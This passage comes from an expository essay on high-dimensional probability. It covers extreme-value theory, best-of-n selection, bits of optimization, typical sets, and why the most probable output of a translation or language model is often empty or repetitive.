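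The extra condition matters, for example, on a board of 10,000 switches where each setting's score is its straight-line distance from the nearest setting with at most 5,000 switches on. The median score is 0. A setting with 5,050 switches on is 50 flips away, which by Pythagoras's theorem is a straight-line distance of √50, or about 7. Around 16% of settings score at least that much, whereas the bound for convex functions would allow fewer than one in 100,000.

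The features also have to be close to independent. If we wire all 100 switches on the original board to one coin toss, the number of "on" switches is 0 half the time and 100 the other half. The count doesn't concentrate, because the board effectively has one dimension. Weaker dependence does less harm. The coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 depend on one another slightly, since their squares add up to 1, and Maurey proved in 1979 that scores of randomly shuffled lists concentrate too. Massart cites later work that extends results like Talagrand's to Markov chains, in which each value depends on the one before it. Real data may not meet these assumptions. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues found that real image classes occupy smaller regions than such theories typically assume.

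Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't guarantee that the optimum is much better than a random option. On the unit sphere, the maximum of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can be anywhere from 0 to 1.57 above the median. For example, suppose a point's score is the sum of the absolute values of its 1,000 coordinates, divided by √1,000. This score is about 0.80 at a typical point and 1 at its maximum, where all the coordinates have the same size. The maximum is about 30 standard deviations above the average, nearly as far as for the linear score, but only 25% higher than the score of a typical point.

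### Every point is somebody's north pole

The north pole is 31.6 standard deviations out because we chose to score points by how far north they lie. We could instead use a linear score that measures how far points lie in the direction of any other point on the sphere. That point would then be the optimum and would also be 31.6 standard deviations out, even if it had been drawn at random. The uniform distribution has the same density everywhere on the sphere, so no point is atypical in itself, just as no numbered ticket in Laplace's urn is.

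The optimum's other features depend on the direction in which the score increases. If the score is the first coordinate, the optimum's first coordinate is 1 and the other 999 are 0. The largest coordinate of a random point, ignoring signs, is usually about 0.11, so this optimum looks very strange. If the direction is chosen at random, the optimum looks as ordinary as the secret switch pattern did.

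## How good and how rare the best of many options is (1928 to 2008)

Concentration bounds limit the share of options that can score far above the median. Best-of-n sampling draws n options independently from the baseline distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Extreme-value theory predicts how high that score will be.

### The largest of n draws

Let P(x) be the chance that one draw scores x or less. The best of n draws scores x or less only if every draw does, which has probability P(x)ⁿ. In 1928, the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found that, for large n and after a suitable change of scale, this probability can settle into only three forms. Boris Gnedenko gave a full proof in 1943. As *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables* (2015) explains, the form depends on the right tail of the distribution, meaning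 how quickly very high scores become rare:

- If scores have an upper limit, and the chance of coming within a small distance of it shrinks as a power of that distance, the best score follows a Weibull law. A score spread evenly between 0 and 1 is an example.
- If scores have no upper limit and high ones become rare faster than any power of x, the best score follows a Gumbel law. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is an example.
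- If the chance of exceeding x falls as a power, such as 1/x³, the best score follows a Fréchet law.

Hansen (2020), in *The Three Extreme Value Distributions*, roughly estimates the best score among n draws as the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. On average, one of the n draws will be above that level.

If scores are normally distributed, the chance that one is more than x standard deviations above the average is roughly exp(−x²/2) when x is large. Setting this equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The exact chance is smaller by a factor of about 2.5 times x, so the true value of x is a little lower.

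The table compares three distributions and gives every level in standard deviations above the average. The two-sided exponential is symmetric, and its tails shrink in proportion to e⁻ˣ. Under the power law, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1.

| Draws | √(2 ln n) | Normal | Two-sided exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 3.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| 10⁶ | 5.3 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 114 |
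| 10¹² | 7.4 | 7.0 | 19 | 11,500 |

With normal scores, going from a thousand draws to a trillion only raises the best score from 3.1 to 7.0 standard deviations above the average. Similarly, the best of a million random switchboard settings scores about 74, which is 4.8 standard deviations above average. Under the power law, every thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the best score by ten.

The best normal score is also much easier to predict than the best power-law score. In nine out of ten batches of a million normal draws, the best is between 4.5 and 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. Under the power law, the best of a million draws is typically around 100, but nine out of ten batches fall between about 70 and 270.

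The three laws don't correspond exactly to the distinction between light and heavy tails. The lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal, has a heavy tail, but *Extreme fluctuations in noisy task-completion landscapes on scale-free networks* lists it in the Gumbel class beside the normal. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the best of a million draws from the lognormal is about 53 standard deviations above the average.

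Even a thin exponential tail can produce larger extremes than people used to the bell curve expect. *Theory of Financial Risk* puts the median of the best of 10,000 draws from a two-sided exponential distribution at 6.3 standard deviations. The corresponding figure for normal draws is 3.8.

These limits are approximations, and for normal scores they become accurate only slowly as the number of draws grows. Hansen simulated ten million batches of 100 normal draws and ten million of 1,000. The distribution of the batch maxima differed visibly from the Gumbel law, though less so for the larger batches. The rarity of high scores is a more serious problem in practice. Anyone who predicts the best of a trillion draws from a sample of a thousand has to assume the shape of the tail, because the sample contains almost no scores from it.

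### The best of 2ᴺ options

Suppose we could look at all the options instead of only a sample. The physicist Bernard Derrida studied this case as a model of a spin glass, a magnetic material in which the atoms' magnetic directions, or spins, interact in a disordered way. Each of N spins points up or down, so there are 2ᴺ arrangements. In *The Random Energy Model* (1980), Derrida draws each arrangement's energy independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance NJ²/2, where J is a constant.

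The average number of arrangements near energy E is roughly 2ᴺ × exp(−E²/(NJ²)). This number is enormous when E is close to 0 and drops below one when E is more than NJ√(ln 2) from 0, so almost no sample has an energy beyond that point. Dividing that distance by the standard deviation, J√(N/2), shows that the most extreme energy is about √(2N ln 2), or √(1.39N), standard deviations from 0. This is the √(2 ln n) formula with n = 2ᴺ.

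For 100 spins, the formula gives 11.8 standard deviations, compared with 10 for the best setting of the switchboard. *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021) reports a numerical sample with 23 spins, which gives about 8.4 million energies. The highest energy was about 5.7 standard deviations above 0 and the lowest was about 5.2 below, compared with 5.6 from the formula.

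The energies in Derrida's model don't depend on the pattern of spins, so apart from its energy, the best arrangement looks as ordinary as the secret switch pattern. Searching by flipping one spin at a time also doesn't help, because each flip produces an energy unrelated to the last. On average, we would have to check about half of the 2ᴺ arrangements to find the best one.

In most real problems, similar options have similar scores. In *Derrida's random energy models*, Kistler (2014) works through a version by Derrida that allows for this. We can picture it by dividing the board of switches into a left half and a right half. Each setting of the left half has a random bonus, which goes to every complete setting that includes it. Each complete setting also has its own random bonus, and its score is the sum of the two.

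If the shared bonus accounts for at most half of the variance, the best score is still about √(1.39N) standard deviations above the mean, even though many scores are correlated. The two bonuses contribute to the winning score in proportion to their variances, so a shared bonus with 30% of the variance supplies 30% of that score.

If the shared bonus accounts for more than half of the variance, the best score is lower than it would be with independent scores, because there are only 2^(N/2) left halves to choose from. Suppose the shared bonus accounts for 80% of the variance and N is 100. In units of the whole score's standard deviation, matching the best independent score of 11.8 would require a shared bonus of 9.4, but the largest one available is about 7.4. The largest individual bonus among options with that left half adds 3.7, for a total of 11.2.

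### Fifty-nine draws

To use extreme-value theory, we need to know the shape of the tail. We don't need to know it if we only care how an option ranks among the others. Samuel Brooks pointed out in *A Discussion of Random Methods for Seeking Maxima* (1958) that elementary probability gives the exact number of random trials an experimenter needs.

Suppose we want an option from the top 5%. Each draw misses with probability 0.95, so n independent draws all miss with probability 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% when n is 59, so 59 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the objective.

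The same calculation gives about 3 million draws for the top one in a million. Hansen's formulas also imply that the best of n draws beats a fraction n/(n + 1) of all options on average, so the best of 59 is typically around the top 1.7%.

Devroye and Krzyzak (2002) call this universality "both appealing and limiting". It is limiting because the guarantee covers an option's rank but not its score, and we usually care about the score. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all options can have almost the same score, so an option can beat 95% of them while scoring only slightly better than a typical one.

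Polyak and Shcherbakov (2016), in *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?*, measured the difference on one of the easiest problems they could find. The options fill a ball of radius 1. An option's score is how far it lies in one chosen direction, so the maximum is 1. In ten dimensions, it takes about 8.9 million random draws to have a 95% chance that at least one scores 0.95 or more. The table extends their calculation to other dimensions and adds the score at which the top 5% begins.

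| Dimension | Lowest score in the top 5% | Draws for a 95% chance of scoring 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 8.9 million |
| 100 | 0.16 | 8 × 10⁵² |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | about 10⁵⁰⁸ |

In every row, 59 draws are enough for a 95% chance of reaching the top 5%. The top 5% begins at almost three quarters of the maximum score in three dimensions, but at a twentieth of it in a thousand dimensions.

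In many dimensions, a high-ranking option can also score well if ordinary options already do, as with the sum of absolute values on the 1,000-dimensional sphere.

*Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) shows that, for an objective in d dimensions with a smooth, rounded peak, the average gap between the best of n draws and the optimum shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/d). At that rate, halving the gap takes 2^(d/2) times as many draws, or 32 times as many in ten dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times in a hundred.

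In *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements*, Zhou and Spall (2026) found the same rate for blind random search, which tests random candidates, when every measurement of the score contains some error. For a rounded peak in more than four dimensions, the remaining gap follows a Weibull law, one of the three forms from 1928. In four dimensions or fewer, the measurement errors set the guaranteed rate instead. Engineers still use blind random search, for example to choose the settings of machine-learning systems, because it needs only scores.

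Brooks didn't recommend random trials for every problem. *A Comparison of Maximum-Seeking Methods* (Brooks, 1959) compared them with three other methods on problems with two factors. The two methods that used earlier results to choose later trials did better than the two that fixed all their trials in advance, and random trials did worse than a regular grid.

Search that uses earlier results can fail too. Polyak and Shcherbakov construct an objective on a ball of radius 100 that has its optimum at one pole. The score rises towards the optimum only in a cap of height 1 around that pole. Everywhere else, it rises towards a lower peak at the opposite pole. In 15 dimensions, the cap holds around 10⁻¹⁵ of the ball's volume, so a search that follows the slope from a random start will almost certainly end at the wrong pole.

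### What the winner looks like

Suppose a score is the sum of 100 independent components, and we keep the highest-scoring of a million draws. The tails of the components' distributions determine whether that draw is slightly above average in every component or extremely high in one.

If each option's total is the sum of 100 independent normal components with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total has a standard deviation of 10. The best of a million totals is about 47.5. The components of that best option are on average only 0.475 standard deviations above the mean, which is too small a shift to notice in any one component.

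The gain is spread across the components because that is the most likely way to reach the total. The probability density of a list of normal components is proportional to exp(−Q/2), where Q is the sum of their squares. If all 100 components equal 0.475, Q/2 is about 11. If one component equals 47.5 and the rest are 0, the total is the same but Q/2 is about 1,128, so the density is lower by a factor of about 10⁴⁸⁵.

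Suppose each component follows the power law from the first table. The total averages 150 with a standard deviation of 8.7. A single component exceeds a large value x with probability 1/x³, so the chance that one of the 100 components does so is about 100/x³. This equals one in a million when x is 464. The best of a million totals is therefore roughly 464 above the average, with nearly all of the excess coming from one component and the other 99 having ordinary values.

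For two components to each supply at least half of the excess, both would have to exceed about 232. The chance of this is about 3 in 100 billion, some 30,000 times smaller than the chance that one component supplies all of the excess. The largest of 100 components is normally around 5, so the best option has one component about a hundred times larger than expected.

This pattern appears only far from the average. Sums of many power-law components behave much like normal sums near the middle of their range, and in this example the single large component begins to dominate at about three standard deviations. A designer who has seen only ordinary totals could easily expect the best option's total to be spread evenly across its components, as in the normal case.

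The exponential distribution is on the boundary. For positive exponential components, the density of a list depends only on its total, so all ways of dividing a given total among the components are equally likely.

### How far selection moves a feature

We can also predict how selection changes a feature that is only partly related to the score. Let S be the score and F the feature, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Let r be their correlation, which is 1 if they rise together exactly, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. If S and F are jointly normal, we can always write

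F = rS + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is independent of S.

Selecting by score changes S but not E, because E contains no information about the score. If the chosen option scores z standard deviations above the average, E still averages 0, so **the feature shifts by rz standard deviations on average**, with a spread of √(1 − r²) around that average. The result for the average, but not for the spread, also holds for non-normal scores if the average of F rises in a straight line with S.

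The switchboard provides a check. Let the feature be the number of "on" switches among the first ten. This number has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √2.5, or 1.58. Its covariance with the total is its own variance, 2.5, because the other 90 switches are independent of it. The total has a standard deviation of 5, so the correlation is 2.5/(1.58 × 5) = 0.316.

At the optimum, z is 10, so the formula predicts a shift of 3.16 standard deviations, or 3.16 × 1.58 = 5 switches. This raises the average from 5 to 10, which is correct because all ten switches are on. For the best of a million random settings, z is 4.8 and the predicted shift is 2.4 switches. This raises the average to 7.4, which matches 74 of the 100 switches being on.

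Each switch has a correlation of only 0.1 with the score. At the optimum, every switch is on, which puts each one standard deviation above its average, because a switch is normally on half the time. The whole setting is ten standard deviations from the average because all 100 switches deviate in the same direction.

Most features in a high-dimensional space correlate weakly with any given score. For example, if the score of a point on the 1,000-dimensional sphere is how far north it lies, and the feature is how far it lies in another direction chosen at random, the correlation will typically be about 0.03 in size. The north pole is 31.6 standard deviations from the mean in score, but only about one standard deviation from the mean in this feature.

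Choosing the option with the best score doesn't change the distribution of features that are independent of the score. If the board had another 50 switches that didn't affect the score, about 25 of them would be on in the winning setting, however many settings we tried.

A feature that has zero correlation with the score can still be unusual in high-scoring settings if the variables aren't jointly normal. One example is the number of neighbouring pairs of switches that differ. Flipping every switch leaves this number unchanged but turns a high score into an equally low one, so its correlation with the score is exactly zero. The formula therefore predicts no shift, but in settings with 74 switches on, about 38 of the 99 pairs differ, compared with 49.5 in random settings, a drop of about 2.2 standard deviations. To predict that a feature will stay ordinary, we need to know that it is independent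 of the score, which is much harder to establish from a sample than a lack of correlation.

### Bits of optimization

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a general measure of how strongly a process has selected an outcome. *Measuring Optimization Power* counts the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal to get the number of bits of optimization. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. If the outcomes aren't equally likely, their baseline probabilities replace the count.

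Alex Altair, in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, gives the example of three coin tosses where more heads are better. Getting three heads has a probability of 1/8, so it counts as 3 bits. Getting two heads counts as 1 bit, because half of the eight sequences have at least two.

The best of a million draws typically has about 20 bits. For normal scores, b bits correspond to roughly √(1.39b) standard deviations, the same formula as in Derrida's model, so each additional bit raises the score by less than the one before.

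Critics have objected that the number of bits depends on the baseline. A hundred successes in a hundred trials count as 100 bits if the baseline is a 50% chance of success in each trial, but only about 32 if it is 80%. Altair agrees. In his example, a rocket brings a sample home from another planet, and the baseline could be that the sample is equally likely to end up anywhere in space, or only anywhere on the orbits that the rocket's fuel allows. The more we assume about the system in advance, the fewer bits we count.

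A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) argues that this moves the whole difficulty into choosing the baseline. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. We can reflect this by giving tacos a lower baseline probability in the desert, but to set that probability we must already know how hard it is to get one there. Another commenter objects that an optimizer would score zero bits of optimization once we understood it well enough to predict what it would do.

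Altair replies that the baseline is meant to describe what we would expect without an optimizer. Learning how an optimizer works makes its results less surprising to us, but doesn't change how surprising they would be without it. This answers the complaint about understanding but doesn't supply a baseline for the desert, and for a person or a company there may be no obvious way to describe what would have happened without any optimization. The problem hardly arises with best-of-n, because we know the distribution we drew from.

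Other critics say the measure ignores how hard the search was. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post noted that the measure leaves out the number of trials. One of them compared a space with one hill to a space with many. Reaching the highest point in either could yield the same number of bits, but finding the highest of many hills seems to take a more powerful optimizer.

Yudkowsky replied that this is a question about effort, which depends on who is searching, because a problem that is trivial for one mind can defeat another. He added that a computer program can now play provably correct checkers, so counting only hard searches would oddly imply that playing checkers takes no optimization power. A later commenter on the post adopted the same distinction, using "power" for the result and "effort" for the work of searching.

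The division is useful as long as nobody confuses the two quantities. On the switchboard, flipping one switch at a time achieves 100 bits in at most 100 trials, while a million random draws achieve about 20. The number of bits measures how rare the result would be without optimization, but it is a poor guide to how much effort the result took.

Bits also don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of coming second out of three, which seems more impressive if second place is almost as good as first than if it is barely better than third. To account for this, the post tries measuring every outcome's value relative to the worst possible one. But then anyone can make the measure as small as they like by adding an imaginary outcome that is terrible and has no chance of happening. Altair thinks a ranking is enough to describe optimization,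 and that numerical values matter only to an agent choosing between gambles.

Options with the same percentile rank can have very different scores. An option at the edge of the top 5% scores 0.73 in a three-dimensional ball but only 0.05 in a 1,000-dimensional one, though it is equally rare in both, at 4.3 bits.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

While bits describe one outcome, KL divergence describes how far selection moves the whole distribution of outcomes. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely each option is under selection than under the baseline, and average this over the options that selection produces.

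For best-of-n, the calculation is short. If no two options tie, Hansen's formula for the density of the largest draw shows that selection multiplies an option's baseline density by n × Pⁿ⁻¹, where P is the share of options that score below it. The KL divergence is therefore

ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln P for the winner).

The winner's P has density n × Pⁿ⁻¹ between 0 and 1, so the average of ln P is −1/n. This gives

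KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

As in Brooks's calculation, the result does not depend on the baseline distribution or the number of dimensions. It is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The KL divergence is 5.9 nats for a thousand draws, 12.8 for a million and 26.6 for a trillion. Ties reduce it, and if every option has the same score, selection changes nothing and the divergence is 0.

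Choosing at random from the top 1/n of options gives a KL divergence of exactly ln n. The divergence for best-of-n is about one nat lower because its winner sometimes falls outside the top 1/n.

The multiplier n × Pⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n, so the best of n draws is at most n times as likely as a single baseline draw to have any given property. If one baseline draw in a billion has some property, the best of a thousand has it at most one time in a million, whatever the objective. The bound holds because the winner can have the property only if at least one of the n draws does.

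If a fuse blows when more than 80 switches are on, this limit means that the best of a million draws will blow it at most about once in 7,000 attempts. The limit does not apply to a search that builds on its earlier results, such as one that flips the switches one at a time.

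## Why the most probable outcome is not a typical one (1948 to 2026)

If an outcome's score is its probability under the baseline distribution, the optimum is the mode, the most probable outcome. In high dimensions, even the mode is often unlike almost everything the distribution produces.

### A coin that lands heads 90% of the time

Suppose we toss a coin 1,000 times, and it lands heads with probability 0.9. The most likely single sequence is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of every toss. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁵². The online notes *AEP and Typicality* compare this with the probability of any particular sequence of 900 heads and 100 tails, which is about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹. All heads is therefore about 2³¹⁷ times as likely, which makes it the best guess for the exact sequence.

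Yet almost every run has close to 100 tails. The standard deviation is 9.5 tails, and about 96% of runs have between 81 and 119. A run with no tails is 10.5 standard deviations below the average.

We can see why by adding tails one at a time. Each extra tail makes a sequence a ninth as likely, but there are many places to put it. A thousand sequences have exactly one tail, so together they are about 111 times as likely as all heads. The 499,500 sequences with two tails are together about 6,200 times as likely as all heads.

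Each additional tail makes a sequence 9 times less probable, but going from k tails to k + 1 multiplies the number of sequences by (1000 − k)/(k + 1). The total probability of all sequences with k tails therefore rises with k while this factor is above 9, which holds until k reaches 100. About 2⁴⁶⁴ sequences have exactly 100 tails, and their combined probability is about 4%.

The most probable number of tails is 100, which is typical, but the most probable sequence has no tails. Whether the most probable outcome is typical depends on how finely we divide the outcomes.

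### Shannon's typical set

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generalized this in 1948 using minus the base-2 logarithm of a sequence's probability. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, each head adds 0.152 bits to this quantity and each tail adds 3.32 bits. The average per toss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits, which is the coin's entropy, H.

Since the total is a sum of independent contributions, the law of large numbers applies to it. For n independent draws from one distribution, as n grows,

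−(1/n) log₂ P(x₁, …, xₙ) → H.

More exactly, the chance that the left side differs from H by more than any fixed amount ε shrinks to zero. This is the asymptotic equipartition property. The typical set consists of the sequences for which the difference is at most ε.

If ε is 0.1, the typical set for 1,000 tosses contains every sequence with 69 to 131 tails. It holds about 99.9% of the probability but only around 2⁵⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The all-heads sequence is outside the set because its information content is too low, at 0.152 bits per toss.

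Leaving the mode out of the typical set is partly a matter of definition, since we could add all heads to the set and change almost nothing. The smallest set that holds 99.9% of the probability includes all heads, because we build that set by taking the most likely sequences first. But Stanford Data Compression Class' *Asymptotic Equipartition Property* states that any set substantially smaller than the typical set has negligible probability. In our example, the 2³⁰⁰ most likely sequences together have a probability of about one in ten million.

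The effect occurs only when some outcomes are more likely than others. With a fair coin, as on the switchboard, every sequence is equally probable, so every sequence is in the typical set and there is no unique mode.

### The Gaussian shell

A continuous distribution gives every point a probability of zero, so its mode is the point where the probability density is highest. For the standard Gaussian, the distribution with independent bell-curve coordinates, the density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the origin, so the mode is the origin.

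The density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions falls with distance r from the origin in proportion to exp(−r²/2), but the amount of space at that distance grows in proportion to rᵈ⁻¹. Their product, rᵈ⁻¹ × exp(−r²/2), peaks at r = √(d − 1), so draws typically lie about √d from the origin. In 1,000 dimensions this distance is 31.6, and about 95% of draws land between 30.2 and 33.0. The density at the origin is around 10²¹⁷ times the density on this shell, yet the chance that a draw lands within half the usual distance of the origin is below 10⁻¹³⁸.

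*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on a plain grey one. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it, because every sample's pixels vary around grey.

### How a change of coordinates moves the mode

Suppose we record eᶻ instead of z for each coordinate, as we might record an earthquake's energy instead of its magnitude. The density of z peaks at 0, but the density of eᶻ peaks at about 0.37, where z is −1, because the new scale squeezes low values of z together and spreads high ones apart. The probability of a set of outcomes stays the same. For example, half of all draws have z below 0, and those same draws have eᶻ below 1.

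In 1,000 dimensions, the new mode has every z equal to −1. Its distance from the old origin is √1000, or about 31.6, so it lies on the shell where most draws fall. It is still atypical, because the sum of its z values is about 31.6 standard deviations below average.

We could also replace each coordinate with its percentile. That turns the Gaussian into the uniform cube of dials, where every point has the same density, so there is no unique mode. We therefore have to name the coordinates when we make a claim about the mode of a density. Coin sequences and texts are discrete, so changing coordinates doesn't change their modes.

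### The likeliest translation

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) derives an equipartition property for long texts that a model generates. With high probability, the average negative log-probability per token of such a text is close to the average entropy of the distributions from which the model sampled its tokens.

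The mode is harder to find for a language model than for a coin, because each token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. Greedy search takes the most likely token at every step. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that greedy search can miss a very likely word that comes only after an unlikely one. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, but it can also miss the mode.

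*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the mode exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof constructs a model whose first tokens are chosen by fair coin tosses and represent the true or false values of the variables in a logical formula. If those values satisfy the formula, the text ends. If they don't, one more random token follows, which halves the text's probability. The most probable text therefore gives a solution to the formula whenever one exists, so finding the mode is at least as hard as finding such a solution, which is known to be NP-hard.

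Real translation models turned out to be easier to search. Every added token lowers a text's probability, so the program Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* could abandon any partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set, using a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The BLEU score in the table measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

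| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Beam search gave usable translations only because it often failed to find the most probable one. Even when it kept 100 partial translations at each step, it missed the most probable translation for 54% of sentences.

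An empty translation can be more probable than a good one. If each token of a good 30-token translation has a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a billion. An empty translation with a probability of one in a million is then about a thousand times more probable, although a random draw would almost never be empty.

When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable remaining translations were still less than half its length. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search, which finds the most probable translation, scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for beam search.

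### Loops in generated text

In open-ended writing, high probability leads to repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, to continue the openings of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token. A perplexity of 12 means the tokens are about as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely ones.

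| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |

At these rates, a 200-token passage from beam search is about 10¹⁸⁴ times as probable as one written by a person. The loops continued because each repetition of a phrase made it more likely to be repeated again. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts, it stopped before adding anything, a result much like the empty translations.

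Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text isn't the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, larger models with the same training would not solve the problem. But part of the gap in probability may need no special explanation, because any varied source, such as the biased coin, produces sequences less probable than its mode. This doesn't explain why the high-probability texts loop.

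The row for plain sampling shows a different problem. If GPT-2 matched human writing exactly, its samples would have the same perplexity as human text, but their perplexity is nearly twice as high. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the difference to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens available at each step, which together receive too much probability. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. It came first in an evaluation that combined human judgements with statistics, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.67 for plain sampling. The best-scoring text was therefore somewhat more probable than plain samples but still far less probable than the mode.

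### Model error or geometry?

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the empty translations on the model, which they thought failed to account for whether a translation conveys its source's meaning. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) supports this with a search for a model's ten most probable translations of a sentence. In one example, the empty translation ranked first and the best translation ranked tenth.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the use of the mode. They found that random samples from translation models reproduced various statistics of the training data well, while beam search output deviated from them. Even the most likely translations had so little probability that the choice of mode was "essentially arbitrary". They recommended using the whole distribution, for example by choosing the candidate that agrees best with the others.

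*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) showed that even a perfect model can have a bad mode. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small share of the training examples contain one of ten equally common bad outputs. Each good abstract has a probability of about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, so a bad output becomes the mode once the bad share exceeds about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion is more than enough, though a perfect model would then produce a bad sample only about once in a trillion draws. If there are only 20 good outputs, as there might be when translating a short sentence, the bad share has to exceed a third before a bad output becomes the mode.

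With a different kind of noise, the mode can be better than a typical sample. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake, which is the biased coin again with mistakes as tails. A typical story has about ten mistakes, but the most probable ones have none, which is what a reader would want. Only about one story in 38,000 has no mistakes, so the mode is again atypical (the paper's figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is the chance that every word is wrong).

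Several results help separate the two explanations. If the geometric explanation is right, bad modes should be most common where many different outputs are acceptable, because each good output then gets a smaller share of the probability. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) argues for the same link. Yoshida and colleagues tested it with exact searches. In their Chinese–English translation model, 57.7% of modes were empty, and longer sentences had empty modes more often. The model's probability for the empty translation fell as sentences grew longer, but more slowly than the probability of each good translation. If the model had just become worse at ruling out empty translations, the probability of the empty translation should have risen.

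They also searched LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 instructions. Its most likely answer was empty for 70.7% of them, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on complete answers. When the researchers fixed the output length, the most likely outputs of their translation and story-writing models were almost always fluent, provided there was room for a sentence. They could only test lengths of up to 12 tokens.

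Other results point to model error. Plain samples from GPT-2 differed measurably from human text, which geometry can't explain. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) reports that plain sampling also did worse than beam search in translation. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiments, a larger and more carefully tuned Transformer had empty modes for 25.8% of sentences, about half the rate of the smaller one. If bad modes came only from noise that the model had learned perfectly, improving the model on the same data wouldn't remove them. The larger system came from a separate project, though, so the comparison isn't controlled.

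Both explanations are therefore partly right, and it is hard to tell them apart by looking at the mode. If an output should have a probability of one in a quadrillion and the model gives it one in a trillion, a training set of a billion examples will almost never contain it, so training does little to correct the error. Random samples won't reveal the error either, but a search for the most probable output can still find it.

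### Language models in 2026

LLaMA-7B is small by 2026 standards, so we can't infer from these searches whether the modes of the leading models are empty. Samples still miss the mode for the same reason as before. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the likeliest word has a probability of 0.45. If that held at every step, a sample of 100 words would match the greedy text with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The paper treats the flatness and repetition of high-probability text as a separate problem, since samples would miss the mode even if it were excellent.

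*Beyond Tokens* reports that methods which maximize probability still often produce repetitive, predictable text, but that greedy search remains widely used, including in a report on Google's Gemini models. Greedy search can make sense when a question has one right answer, because few outputs are acceptable and the mode may be both typical and correct.

Loops have causes besides maximization. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes small models that read text from images, reviews work attributing repetition to the search method, repetitive training data and the inner workings of the networks, and concludes that it has no single root cause. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) studies loops in pruned language models, which have had some of their parameters removed to save computing. It separates the chance that a text enters a loop from the chance that it stays there, and its analysis also covers sampling.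 Pruning can damage a model, so loops in pruned models are weak evidence about full-sized ones.

### The densest images

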